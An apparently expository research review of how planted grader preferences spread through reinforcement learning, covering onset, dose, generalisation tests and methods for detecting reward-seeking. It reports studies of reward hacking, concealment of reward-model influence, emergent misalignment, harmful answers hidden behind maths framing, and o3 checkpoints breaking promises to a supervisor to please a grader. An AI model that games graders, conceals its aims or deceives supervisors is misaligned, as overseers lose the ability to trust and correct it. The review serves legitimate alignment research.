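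Shortcut prevalence can be much higher than the feature's share of all answers. At an α of 0.5, an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose 5% of all answers have the feature and that, whether or not they have it, 60% of answers have a clean score of at least 0.49 and 20% have one of at least 0.99. The feature would then appear in 14% of the high-scoring answers.

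The onset is the first step at which the gap and the prevalence, each averaged over five steps, both pass their thresholds. The thresholds were 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 for the gap and 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% for prevalence. At this α, the gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% or 24% of all answers. The researchers applied all 12 combinations, took the most common result as the onset, and used the full range to measure uncertainty. The table also gives each feature's odds ratio, which measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers over the first 60 steps.

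| Dataset | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

In the other two runs, tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, the policy never took up the bias. If training had stopped at step 60, none of the eight runs would have shown any uptake.

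Within each dataset, biases with higher odds ratios began earlier. The researchers argue that when a feature tends to accompany good answers, training on quality spreads it before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so the quality reward worked against it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs. If onset had nothing to do with the odds ratio, both datasets would still show this order by chance one time in 36. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common each feature was at the start, which could matter just as much.

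After onset, five of the six biases spread quickly. On HealthBench, the prevalence of the favoured "feel free" style of closing rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The exception was the VerInstruct layout bias, which favoured answers in three parts and took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Of the six features, this layout was also the hardest for the untrained model to produce on request. To fit a layout, a policy has to reorganise the whole answer, which takes longer to learn than adding a stock closing sentence.

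### Changing the size of the bonus

The researchers repeated the HealthBench wording and VerInstruct layout runs with an α of 0.3 and of 1.0.

| α | Wording: onset | Wording: steps from 20% to 60% | Layout: onset | Layout: steps from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 | 316 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 | 301 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 | 262 | 143 |

A larger bonus made both the layout and the wording start to spread earlier. It did not change how fast the layout spread, and raising α above 0.5 had little effect on how fast the wording spread. GRPO's standardisation may partly explain this, since it shrinks the advantage of a larger bonus.

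Some of the change in onset may come from the rule used to define it. A reward gap of 0.08 corresponds to 27% of all answers when α is 0.3, but only 8% when α is 1.0. If the researchers kept the same thresholds, a larger bonus would bring the onset forward even if the feature spread at the same rate. The step at which prevalence reached 20% doesn't depend on the gap. With larger bonuses, that step still came sooner for wording (139, 93 and 80) but hardly changed for layout (171, 171 and 169). Experiments that compare doses should therefore define onset by the share of all answers that have the feature, which means the same thing at every dose.

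At an α of 0.3, the wording bias had a lower odds ratio than the layout bias (0.79 against 0.88) but began 183 steps earlier. The order was the same at an α of 1.0. These runs don't support the paper's claim that biases with lower odds ratios began later at every bonus size. The two runs used different datasets, so the comparison is loose, but the odds ratio is probably only a rough guide to when a bias begins.

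### Tracking quality with a separate "gold" reward

Training against a planted preference can make the policy worse at its task, and the grader's own score will not show it. The usual remedy is to score the policy with a second grader that isn't used in training. This design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

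The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-N followed

d · (a − c · d)

which peaks at d = a/2c, where a and c are constants fitted to the data. For PPO the formula was d · (a − c · log d).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3. A reward model probably needs far fewer comparisons to learn a simple planted preference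 than to learn quality, so longer training could keep strengthening the preference after the answers have stopped improving.

In a planting experiment, the unmodified grader can serve as the gold standard, as the clean judge does in CHERRL. But it shares the planted grader's other biases, so experimenters also need an outside test. CHERRL used several, including IFBench and HealthBench. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7 and the policy trained with the clean judge alone scored 33.3. The policies trained with planted biases scored 27.3 (wording), 27.3 (layout) and 23.7 (self-praise). On HealthBench, training with the clean judge alone raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the policies trained with planted biases scored 44.4 (wording), 43.2 (tone) and 36.1 (self-praise).

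The tone bias lowered the score by about four points relative to the clean run, a loss that doesn't show in a comparison with the starting model. The choice of test also matters. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5, perhaps because the judging model is also biased toward self-praise.

### Choosing doses and checkpoints

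For the finance adviser, reasonable doses would be b/β values of −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The zero dose is the neutral control run. Kim and Choi varied the dose by scaling only the part of the reward that differed between two judges. At zero, the transfer disappeared, although the policy moved as far as before. The −1 dose reverses the preference to check that the policy follows its direction. On a log-odds scale, the expected curve is a straight line through the zero dose, so departures are easy to see.

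Testing a preference at too few levels can suggest a threshold that isn't there. *Behavioral Canaries* varied the share of training examples that carried its planted pattern. The signal in the policy was clear at 1%, weaker at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%, and the researchers suggest that reinforcement learning fails to transmit preferences below some minimum rate. But if the signal were proportional to the rate, a score of 0.08 at 1% would fall to 0.008 at 0.1%, which would also be too small to distinguish from noise. Training more policies at the low rates, or testing a few rates above 1%, would help distinguish between these explanations.

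Checkpoints should be close together. In a run as fast as the HealthBench wording run, the policy could go from almost no uptake to near saturation between checkpoints saved 50 steps apart. Counting the feature in the training answers takes little compute, so experimenters can do it at every step and save the weights about every ten steps for the probes. Intermediate checkpoints also show reversals. In two of Kim and Choi's configurations, the policy's preference moved one way early in training and had reversed by the last step. If a run ends at step 500, for example, with no onset, its result is "later than step 500", not "never".

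Comparing checkpoints also helps when no clean score is available. The CHERRL researchers gave language models the answers from training, but not the clean scores or the bonuses, and asked them to find the onset. An agent that could choose which steps to compare was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 evenly spaced steps one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

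Plotting uptake against KL divergence as well as steps also helps, because a larger bonus or a higher learning rate can move a policy further in the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A strong penalty could therefore look like resistance to the preference when uptake is plotted against steps, but the penalised and unpenalised runs might fall on the same curve when it is plotted against KL divergence.

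KL divergence has limits as a scale. PPO reaches a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so the two methods need separate plots. KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the preference. Moving from 30% caution to 54% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.12, so if the adviser's total is 5, nearly all of it comes from other changes. Going from 0.1% to 50% requires at least 2.8, which is another reason why rare features are hard to plant.

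### Does training weaken a preference or amplify it?

*Behavioral Canaries* and the CHERRL study seem to disagree. *Behavioral Canaries* describes reinforcement learning as weakening the grader's bias, since the signal in the policy was only 17–23% as large as in the reward model. In CHERRL, most of the planted biases spread rapidly once the policy had found them, and the wording bias on HealthBench appeared in more than half of the high-scoring answers.

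The base rates were very different. Even without training, a policy often ends a medical answer with "feel free to ask", but it almost never writes a particular string of random capitals unless told to.

The strength of the preference and the length of training also differed. In CHERRL, the bonus was available on every answer and was worth half of the quality scale. In *Behavioral Canaries*, the string changed the chance of approval by at most 20 percentage points, and only in the 1% of examples that carried the marker. *Behavioral Canaries* trained for a single pass through the data, while the slowest CHERRL biases took more than 450 steps to appear. A CHERRL policy measured before its bias appeared would also have seemed to weaken its judge's preference.

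The KL penalty probably mattered less, although *Behavioral Canaries* suggests it as the reason for the weakening. The penalty would have allowed a far larger change than the policies showed.

The two measures would make the results look different even if the policies had behaved identically. On the log-probability scale of *Behavioral Canaries*, a rise from 2% of answers to about 2.2% would score 0.08, while a rise from 2% to 60% would score 3.4. CHERRL's prevalence measure overstates how common a feature is, because it counts only high-scoring answers and the bonus itself helps an answer score highly. The VerInstruct layout bias was in 20% of high-scoring answers by about step 171, but its onset came at step 301, presumably because the feature was still much rarer among all answers.

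Neither study varied the base rate while keeping everything else fixed, so we don't know how much each of these differences contributes. The finance experimenters could test the effect of the base rate by planting caution on questions where the untrained adviser is cautious 30% of the time and on others where it is cautious 1% of the time. They would use the same judge, bonus and number of steps for both sets, and report both the log-odds and the share of all answers. If base rate is the main cause, the same preference should look amplified on the first set and weakened on the second.

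## Testing behaviour outside the training situations

All of the finance adviser's results so far come from personal finance questions in much the same form as the training questions. Tests that differ more from training help distinguish a narrow habit from a wider disposition, but they can't rule out reward-seeking.

### Four distances from training

The test closest to training uses new prompts on the same task, such as whether to repay a student loan early or start a pension. The second changes the subject, for example to whether someone whose knee has hurt for a year should have surgery or try physiotherapy first. The third changes the format. The policy runs a household's accounts through software tools for twenty steps, with no one asking it for advice, and the experimenters record how much it moves into insured savings. The test furthest from training looks for a different expression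 of the same value by having the policy choose for itself between 40 credits for certain and a coin flip for 100.

Suppose the policies make the cautious choice at these rates:

| Test | Planted | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New finance questions | 58% | 38% | 20 |
| Medical advice | 47% | 36% | 11 |
| Running the accounts | 35% | 33% | 2 |
| Its own gambles | 41% | 41% | 0 |

Here the preference has spread to a new subject, medicine, but has little effect on what the policy does when nobody asks for advice. If the medical difference had also been zero, the policy would have learned something specific to money, which may be all the judge ever rewarded. If the accounts test had shown a large difference and the gambles with its own credits none, the policy would be cautious on other people's behalf but not its own. The differences need not shrink in this order, but if the policy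 became cautious with its own credits and not with a household's accounts, that would be a reason to check both tests.

A small difference may also mean that the test gives a policy little opportunity to show the preference. The experimenters can check this by telling the neutral policy to be cautious and running the test again. If the policy's score hardly changes, the test could not have detected a planted preference either.

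### Changing the subject and changing the task

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of subject and task separately. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned models to give harmful answers in one of the twelve combinations. The harmful behaviour generally spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. For the finance adviser, medical advice is therefore a fairly close test, and summarising an article about mortgages may be a more distant one.

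Part of the gap between behaviour on the training task and behaviour on other tasks comes from how much room each task leaves for the behaviour. In one experiment, a Llama student model learned to match the word probabilities of a teacher model that Askin and colleagues had fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. The student gave harmful answers to 86% of requests for medical advice, 64% of requests for financial advice and 18% of requests for medical summaries. But even a student whose teacher had been trained to write harmful medical summaries wrote them only 31% of the time. The fall from 86% to 18% therefore overstates how much of the behaviour was lost. A policy trained directly on the distant task is a fairer comparison.

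A reward can also teach a policy to keep a behaviour within one format. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. On new requests of this kind, its rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for those rewritten as a scene in a story. Training had penalised harmful answers to the plain versions, which created an incentive to make harmful answers conditional on the mathematical wording. The finance judge could create a similar condition by rewarding caution only when a question mentions a sum of money.

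### How far trained caution has spread in real models

The character training by Dhoot and colleagues is the closest real counterpart to the finance adviser. Their grader was a copy of the policy prompted with a description of a risk-averse character. It scored the policy's own answers by the probability it assigned to them, across 960 open-ended situations ranging from personal finance to charitable grants. In the Gemma models, the resulting caution transferred strongly to gambles with computing time, and more weakly to gambles with human lives and with a user's money.

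The description concerned resources under the model's own control, so it may be reasonable to interpret it as requiring less caution with a user's money. The finance adviser learns from decisions about other people's money, and might likewise stay indifferent to risk in gambles with its own resources.

Test situations can also differ from training in the size of the stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on much larger ones. According to Dhoot and colleagues, the preference carried over only partially. So a model that advises caution with $5,000 may not do so with $5 million.

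It would also help to know, before training, whether the policy's attitude to risk is consistent across subjects. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models and 100 people on three tasks on different subjects, one of them managing an investment portfolio. Some of the models kept a consistent attitude across tasks. If the untrained adviser's caution about money doesn't predict its caution about health, there is less reason to expect that training one will change the other.

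Tests far from the training situations can also reveal changes that don't express the planted value. Preference for immediate reward rose in all four models that Dhoot and colleagues trained. Someone who has seen this result might describe it as a form of caution, so experimenters should write down beforehand which changes would count as expressing the planted value.

### A habit of choosing option A

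*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* shows how a narrow habit can pass some of these tests. The researchers turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, making a biased version in which the correct answer was always option A and an unbiased version in which its position varied. They trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on each version with GRPO, using three seeds, and tested them on 135 new problems with the correct answer in varying positions.

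The bias came from the training set-up, not from a grader's values. The reward checked whether the chosen letter matched the correct answer. Because the correct answer was always A, a small model that always chose A got the same credit as one that solved every problem. Counterfactual pairs would have found no preference for A in this grader, because moving the correct answer to B would have moved the reward to B as well.

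Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of the new problems after biased training, compared with 33% after unbiased training, and its accuracy was 26% rather than 67%. Llama 3.1-8B also strongly favoured A, choosing it 94% of the time, while the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and mostly didn't develop this preference. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which models developed it.

Some models still worked out the right answer but then chose a wrong option. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then chose A. A language model judged that the reasoning supported the correct option but the final choice was wrong in 66% of this model's answers after biased training, compared with 6% after unbiased training. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this mismatch in 19% of answers after biased training. By either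 measure, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed much of the bias.

The researchers then gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in subjects such as biology and management. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77% of them on average, compared with 27% after unbiased training. One Qwen2.5-3B run rose from 34% to 82%, and one biased Llama 3.2-3B run reached 74%. Fifty questions give only a rough estimate for any one model, but these increases are too large to be sampling noise. The habit of choosing A had spread to new subjects, though every question was still multiple choice.

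### The swap test

The last test asked the model to help choose a career, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each model, then exchanged the two options and sampled again. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the harmful option's share was:

| Training | Harmful option at A | Harmful option at B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% |
| Unbiased | 4% | 0% |
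| Biased | 84% | 0% |
| Biased, then unbiased | 70% | 0% |

The second column shows that mathematics training had taught the model to prefer position A. The first column alone could easily be misread as showing a liking for harm. If such a liking had produced the 84%, the model should have chosen the harmful option at least sometimes when that option was at B. The results for the untrained and unbiased models rule out the possibility that the wording at A was attractive to any model.

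This is a good control because it changes only one thing and separates two explanations that lead to the same prediction in the original test. However, it uses only one prompt. Fifty samples measure the model's response to that prompt fairly well, with a 95% interval of 71–92% for the 84% figure, but they provide little evidence about other moral choices. A habit of choosing A could also hide a weak preference for harm, since the harmful option is at B.

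The equivalent test for the finance adviser separates caution from whatever usually accompanied it in training. If the cautious option was nearly always a savings account, the experimenters could write questions that offer a choice between an uninsured savings account at a bank close to failure and a government bond. A policy that had learned caution would choose the bond, while one that had learned to recommend savings accounts would choose the account. The experimenters should write dozens of both kinds of question and give them to the neutral policy as well.

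### Persistence tests

A persistence test measures how much of a preference remains after further training without the reward that produced it. The experimenters could continue training both the planted and neutral advisers against the unmodified judge for the same number of steps. If the planted adviser then recommends caution in 44% of answers and the neutral one in 39%, the gap between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5.

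Whether the preference persists can depend on which model the KL penalty ties the policy to. If that is still the original starting model, the best policy under the unmodified judge is the same whether or not a preference was planted earlier. Given enough training, the preference should therefore disappear on the training questions, and the test measures only how quickly it does. But if the experimenters restart the penalty from the planted policy, which already favours caution, the best policy keeps the full planted change in the odds. A report of persistence should state which model the penalty used.

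In the position experiments, the researchers trained the biased models for 200 more steps on the unbiased questions. This discouraged the habit of always choosing A, which now earned credit only about a quarter of the time. The judged rate at which Qwen2.5-3B contradicted its own reasoning fell from 66% to 1%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell only from 43% to 25%, still above the 11% after unbiased training.

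The habit of choosing A persisted more outside mathematics. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions after recovery, no lower than the 72–80% measured before. Two Llama 3.2-3B runs remained at 76% and 72%. On the career prompt, the rate of choosing the harmful option at A fell from 84% to 70%, but with 50 samples each, the drop could be chance. Persistence tests therefore need to repeat the probes that are far from the training task, because a policy can recover on that task and keep the habit elsewhere.

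GRPO itself may explain some of the slow recovery, because a model that almost always chooses A rarely produces a group containing any other choice to reinforce.

Preferences can also fade when nothing in the reward opposes them. Khursheed and colleagues first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow several rules, including one to prefer American companies. Later training that rewarded harmful answers or cheating on coding tasks often weakened this preference, although neither reward was related to it.

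### Experiments with a misaligned grader

Most planting experiments use narrow preferences, such as a preference for an animal, a phrase or a layout. A grader with generally harmful values might have a wider effect, but there is little direct evidence for this.

The nearest experiment is one in which Askin and colleagues used a misaligned model to score a student's own text. They fine-tuned the teacher on harmful answers in one combination of subject and task, after which it also behaved harmfully elsewhere. The student started from the original, well-behaved model and answered 240 harmless prompts. The teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. This is equivalent to training with a KL penalty of β = 1 and the reward

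r(y) = log(p_T(y)/p₀(y))

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p₀ the starting model's. At the optimum, the student would become a copy of the teacher on those prompts.

Harmful behaviour transferred to all three models. The figures are average rates of harmful but coherent answers across the twelve combinations of subject and task:

| Model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 41.2% |
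| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 36.5% |

These results come from the best of six learning rates, so a typical run might transfer less. Removing harmful or incoherent student answers before each update made almost no difference (39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama), so the students did not depend on reinforcing their own occasional harmful answers. The choice of prompts mattered more: in a smaller comparison with Llama, the student's rate reached 67% with the general prompts but only 25% with mathematics problems, against 7% for the untrained model.

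The same method worked in reverse. When a well-behaved teacher scored a misaligned student's text, harmful answers fell close to the original model's level, a far more complete recovery than in the position experiments. A teacher that scores every token gives a signal even when all of the student's answers are alike, so these results may overstate what a judge that gives one score per answer would transmit.

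Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, made reward models that favoured harm broadly. They fine-tuned one on 1,000 pairs of medical answers and another on 1,000 pairs of financial answers, with the harmful answer labelled as the winner. In half of the pairs the harm came from acting and in half from holding back, so the models could not succeed by simply favouring action or caution. They tested each model on seven subjects outside its training. The medical model preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs and the financial model in 97%, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The preference was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, at 17% overall for the medical model and 37% for the financial model.

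Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against these reward models, and they describe the risk to a policy as inferred. The size of the score gaps makes that risk hard to predict. On average, the original reward model scored sound answers 37 points higher than harmful ones, while the altered models scored harmful answers only about 3 points higher. With the same KL penalty, the altered models would push a policy towards harm much less strongly than the original would push it towards sound advice.

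A grader may produce a broadly harmful policy even if its own preferences are not broadly harmful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini against a judge prompted to reward inaccurate answers in a single area, such as car maintenance or law. As a control, they used a second judge that rewarded accurate answers. In many of the areas, the policies rewarded for inaccuracy began to give malicious or illegal suggestions on unrelated questions. Testing only for inaccurate answers in the training area would have missed this change, which was the most serious one. The effect was larger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

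Each of Kim and Choi's judges also had a single trait, favouring rude, harsh or persuasive answers. No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on whole-answer scores from a grader already shown to be broadly misaligned. The evidence on reward models, and on judges that give one score per answer, therefore covers only narrow preferences.

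## Telling an adopted preference from pursuit of the grader's approval

In the invented results, the planted adviser recommended caution on medical questions 11 points more often than the neutral one. It may have become more cautious, or it may expect graders to like caution about medicine too. These two kinds of adviser give the same answers and get the same training scores until they come to believe that the grader favours something else, so asking about more subjects would not tell them apart. The difference matters after training, when the adviser may face a different grader or none.

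Reading the policy's reasoning helps only a little. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42%. The checkpoints therefore sometimes acted to satisfy a grader without reasoning openly about one. A model can also discuss its grader at length and then ignore it. The more informative experiments give a model particular beliefs about graders and measure what it does.

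### Rewarding 47 biases and holding back five

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 documents written by another model. The documents described a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases in reward models, including preferences for recipes with chocolate and for financial advice that encourages people to open more accounts. They also stressed that users do not share these preferences. On multiple-choice questions about this fictional world, the trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model.

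The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases. They fine-tuned it on about 74,000 answers, which an earlier version had written under instructions to maximise its reward-model score, after removing the instructions. Next came 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that rewarded the 47 biases and ignored the other five. (One of the 47 was a bias against admitting to the influence of reward models, so the training also taught concealment.)

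The five held-out biases favoured colour words in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese answers, a closing rhyme about the task after a poem, silence about climate change, and a reminder to report crimes at the end of legal answers. The researchers removed fine-tuning examples where any of these could have applied.

Their measure was the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = answers in which the model applied the bias / answers in which the bias was applicable

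The average rates were:

| Stage | 47 rewarded biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The rate for the held-out biases more than doubled, although the simulated reward model did not reward them. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the policy added colour words to its Spanish. It seems to have learned more generally to do what it believed reward models score highly. The held-out rate rose more than the rewarded one, but the two groups contain different biases, so this doesn't show that unrewarded biases spread more easily.

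The documents alone had little effect on behaviour when each began with a marker, which helped to keep its contents from influencing ordinary conversation. When the researchers left out the marker, training on the documents was enough to raise the exploitation rates. Anyone copying the design should therefore measure behaviour right after training on the documents, or they may attribute to the reward a change that the documents caused.

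### New biases announced in the prompt

Marks and colleagues also tested biases that were absent from the model's training data. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that contain code blocks or the word "riveting". They then asked about one of the other articles and checked whether the answer showed the bias.

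A model might use "riveting" more often just because it has read the word, or because training has made it go along with any preference it reads about. To control for this, the researchers also used versions of the article that attributed the same biases to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and people learning English. Their score is the rate after the article about reward models minus the average rate for these four groups. If the model used "riveting" in 40% of answers after the article about reward models and in an average of 25% after the others, the score would be 15 points.

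The score was near zero for the original model and for the model trained only on the documents, and it rose over the later training. General suggestibility can't be the whole explanation, because a more suggestible model would also have followed the physicists. But the model may still have used a reward model's preference as a clue to what users want. The researchers also ran the test with chatbot users as the biased group, but they left that result out of the score because a chat model would likely give users special treatment.

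### Training without the documents

In the most important control, the researchers skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training. The held-out rate rose only from 17% to 20%, compared with 45% in the main run. They repeated the comparison with two other sets of five held-out biases, and both times the rate rose with the documents and fell without them.

Reward for 47 biases therefore did not by itself carry over nearly as strongly to the other five. The model also had to know what the other five were, and nothing about chocolate in recipes suggests colour words in Spanish. The same limit applies to a planted preference. If the finance judge also likes rhyming poems, an adviser trained only on finance questions cannot learn this from its rewards, so even a strongly reward-seeking adviser would not start to rhyme unless it had learned of this preference elsewhere.

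The control has some weaknesses. Without the documents, the model also learned the 47 rewarded biases less well, so the documents may have made training more effective overall. The researchers could not explain why the score for biases announced in the prompt still rose somewhat. They also found that a few fine-tuning examples showed held-out biases despite the filter.

To check whether those examples were responsible, they trained another model with the documents and reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning. Exploitation of the held-out biases still increased. But the reinforcement learning had no filter, so it could have reinforced a held-out bias whenever one appeared in the same answer as a rewarded one. If the two did tend to appear together, the researchers think it was probably because the model associated both with pleasing reward models.

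### A replication on an open model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the design on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents but used DPO for the later training. For each prompt, they sampled several answers under instructions that encouraged the biases to different degrees, and scored each answer by how many of the biases it showed. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They dropped any data in which a held-out bias appeared or could have applied, which removes the main doubt about the run without fine-tuning.

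Their probes covered five of the rewarded biases and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. They wrote every prompt so that the bias clearly applied, so rare cases such as Chinese answers counted as much as common ones. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more.

Plain fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers generalised to held-out biases less well than DPO, according to the post's main text, or not at all, according to its discussion. This may be because DPO contrasts answers that reward models supposedly score highly with answers they don't, whereas fine-tuning also teaches everything else the high-scoring answers have in common. But plain fine-tuning doesn't always fail, since the fine-tuning stage in the original study raised the held-out rate from 20% to 34%. It seems safest to assume that whether a policy learns to pursue approval depends on the training method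 as well as the grader.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into simpler features. One feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it processed the documents about reward-model biases. This is only suggestive evidence of a single aim behind these behaviours, because the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model.

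### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

These experiments show that beliefs about graders can spread a behaviour to new situations. To test whether a model's existing behaviour depends on such beliefs, experimenters need to change the beliefs.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) explains why teaching a model one new belief is not enough to tell whether it is pursuing the grader's approval. Suppose documents convince a model that its grader prefers Python list comprehensions, which build a list in one compact expression, to longer loops, and the model then writes more comprehensions. It may be trying to please the grader. Or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions too, or the documents may just have made them more prominent.

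This problem arose in the team's early trials. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it about a fictional EU regulation in favour of comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different parties all changed their behaviour by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described, so the change couldn't show which party a model was trying to please.

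Their solution was to set the grader against another party and train two copies of the model. One copy reads that the grader prefers a feature f and the other party prefers its opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

where R is the share of answers with feature f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other party. A gap of zero could mean that it ignores both or gives them equal weight. Both copies read about both styles, so extra attention to comprehensions should raise both rates and cancel out. To compare features with different base rates, the researchers usually report the gap in log-odds.

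The experiment used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that handles errors or stops at them. The four parties were a grader at OpenAI, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should influence few models, EU law. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each of two parties. The documents described what the parties preferred but never how AI models behave, because a model might otherwise imitate the behaviour described.

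### Checking the method on models with known aims

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the party the model had learned to please. For example, the gap for the grader-pleasing model was 81 points when the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences about lists.

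On three other coding tests, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader when the user and grader conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the model, not the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training to please users was the least successful of the three kinds of training. When asked directly whom it optimised for, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the other two models named the party they were trained to please 99% and 94% of the time.

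This explanation is plausible, partly because training had moved the gap towards users on all four tests. It also means the sign of a gap can be misleading without a comparison model. If the researchers had measured only the trained model, they would have missed training's effect on most of the tests.

The team ran a more independent check on two models it had not made, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the cheats either model had learned, so the models had apparently acquired a broader interest in what graders reward.

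### Results across o3's training

The main study applied the measure to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. The researchers tested the copies on 14 coding tasks.

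Averaged over the tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew during training. The estimated probability that it was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounds to 100% in all three cases. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably also grew (98%). Individual tasks were less consistent, and on one that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

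These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for variation between training runs, and each copy came from a single run. In a check on a smaller model, the researchers trained one setting five times, and the final rates were within 4 points of each other. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the rates would probably have varied more with fully independent sets. Variation of this size matters little for a gap of 50 points, but it could account for some of the smaller changes. The upward trend also comes from only one reinforcement learning run.

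A second experiment gave the model a moral choice. It could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then using it anyway. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had read that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
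|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

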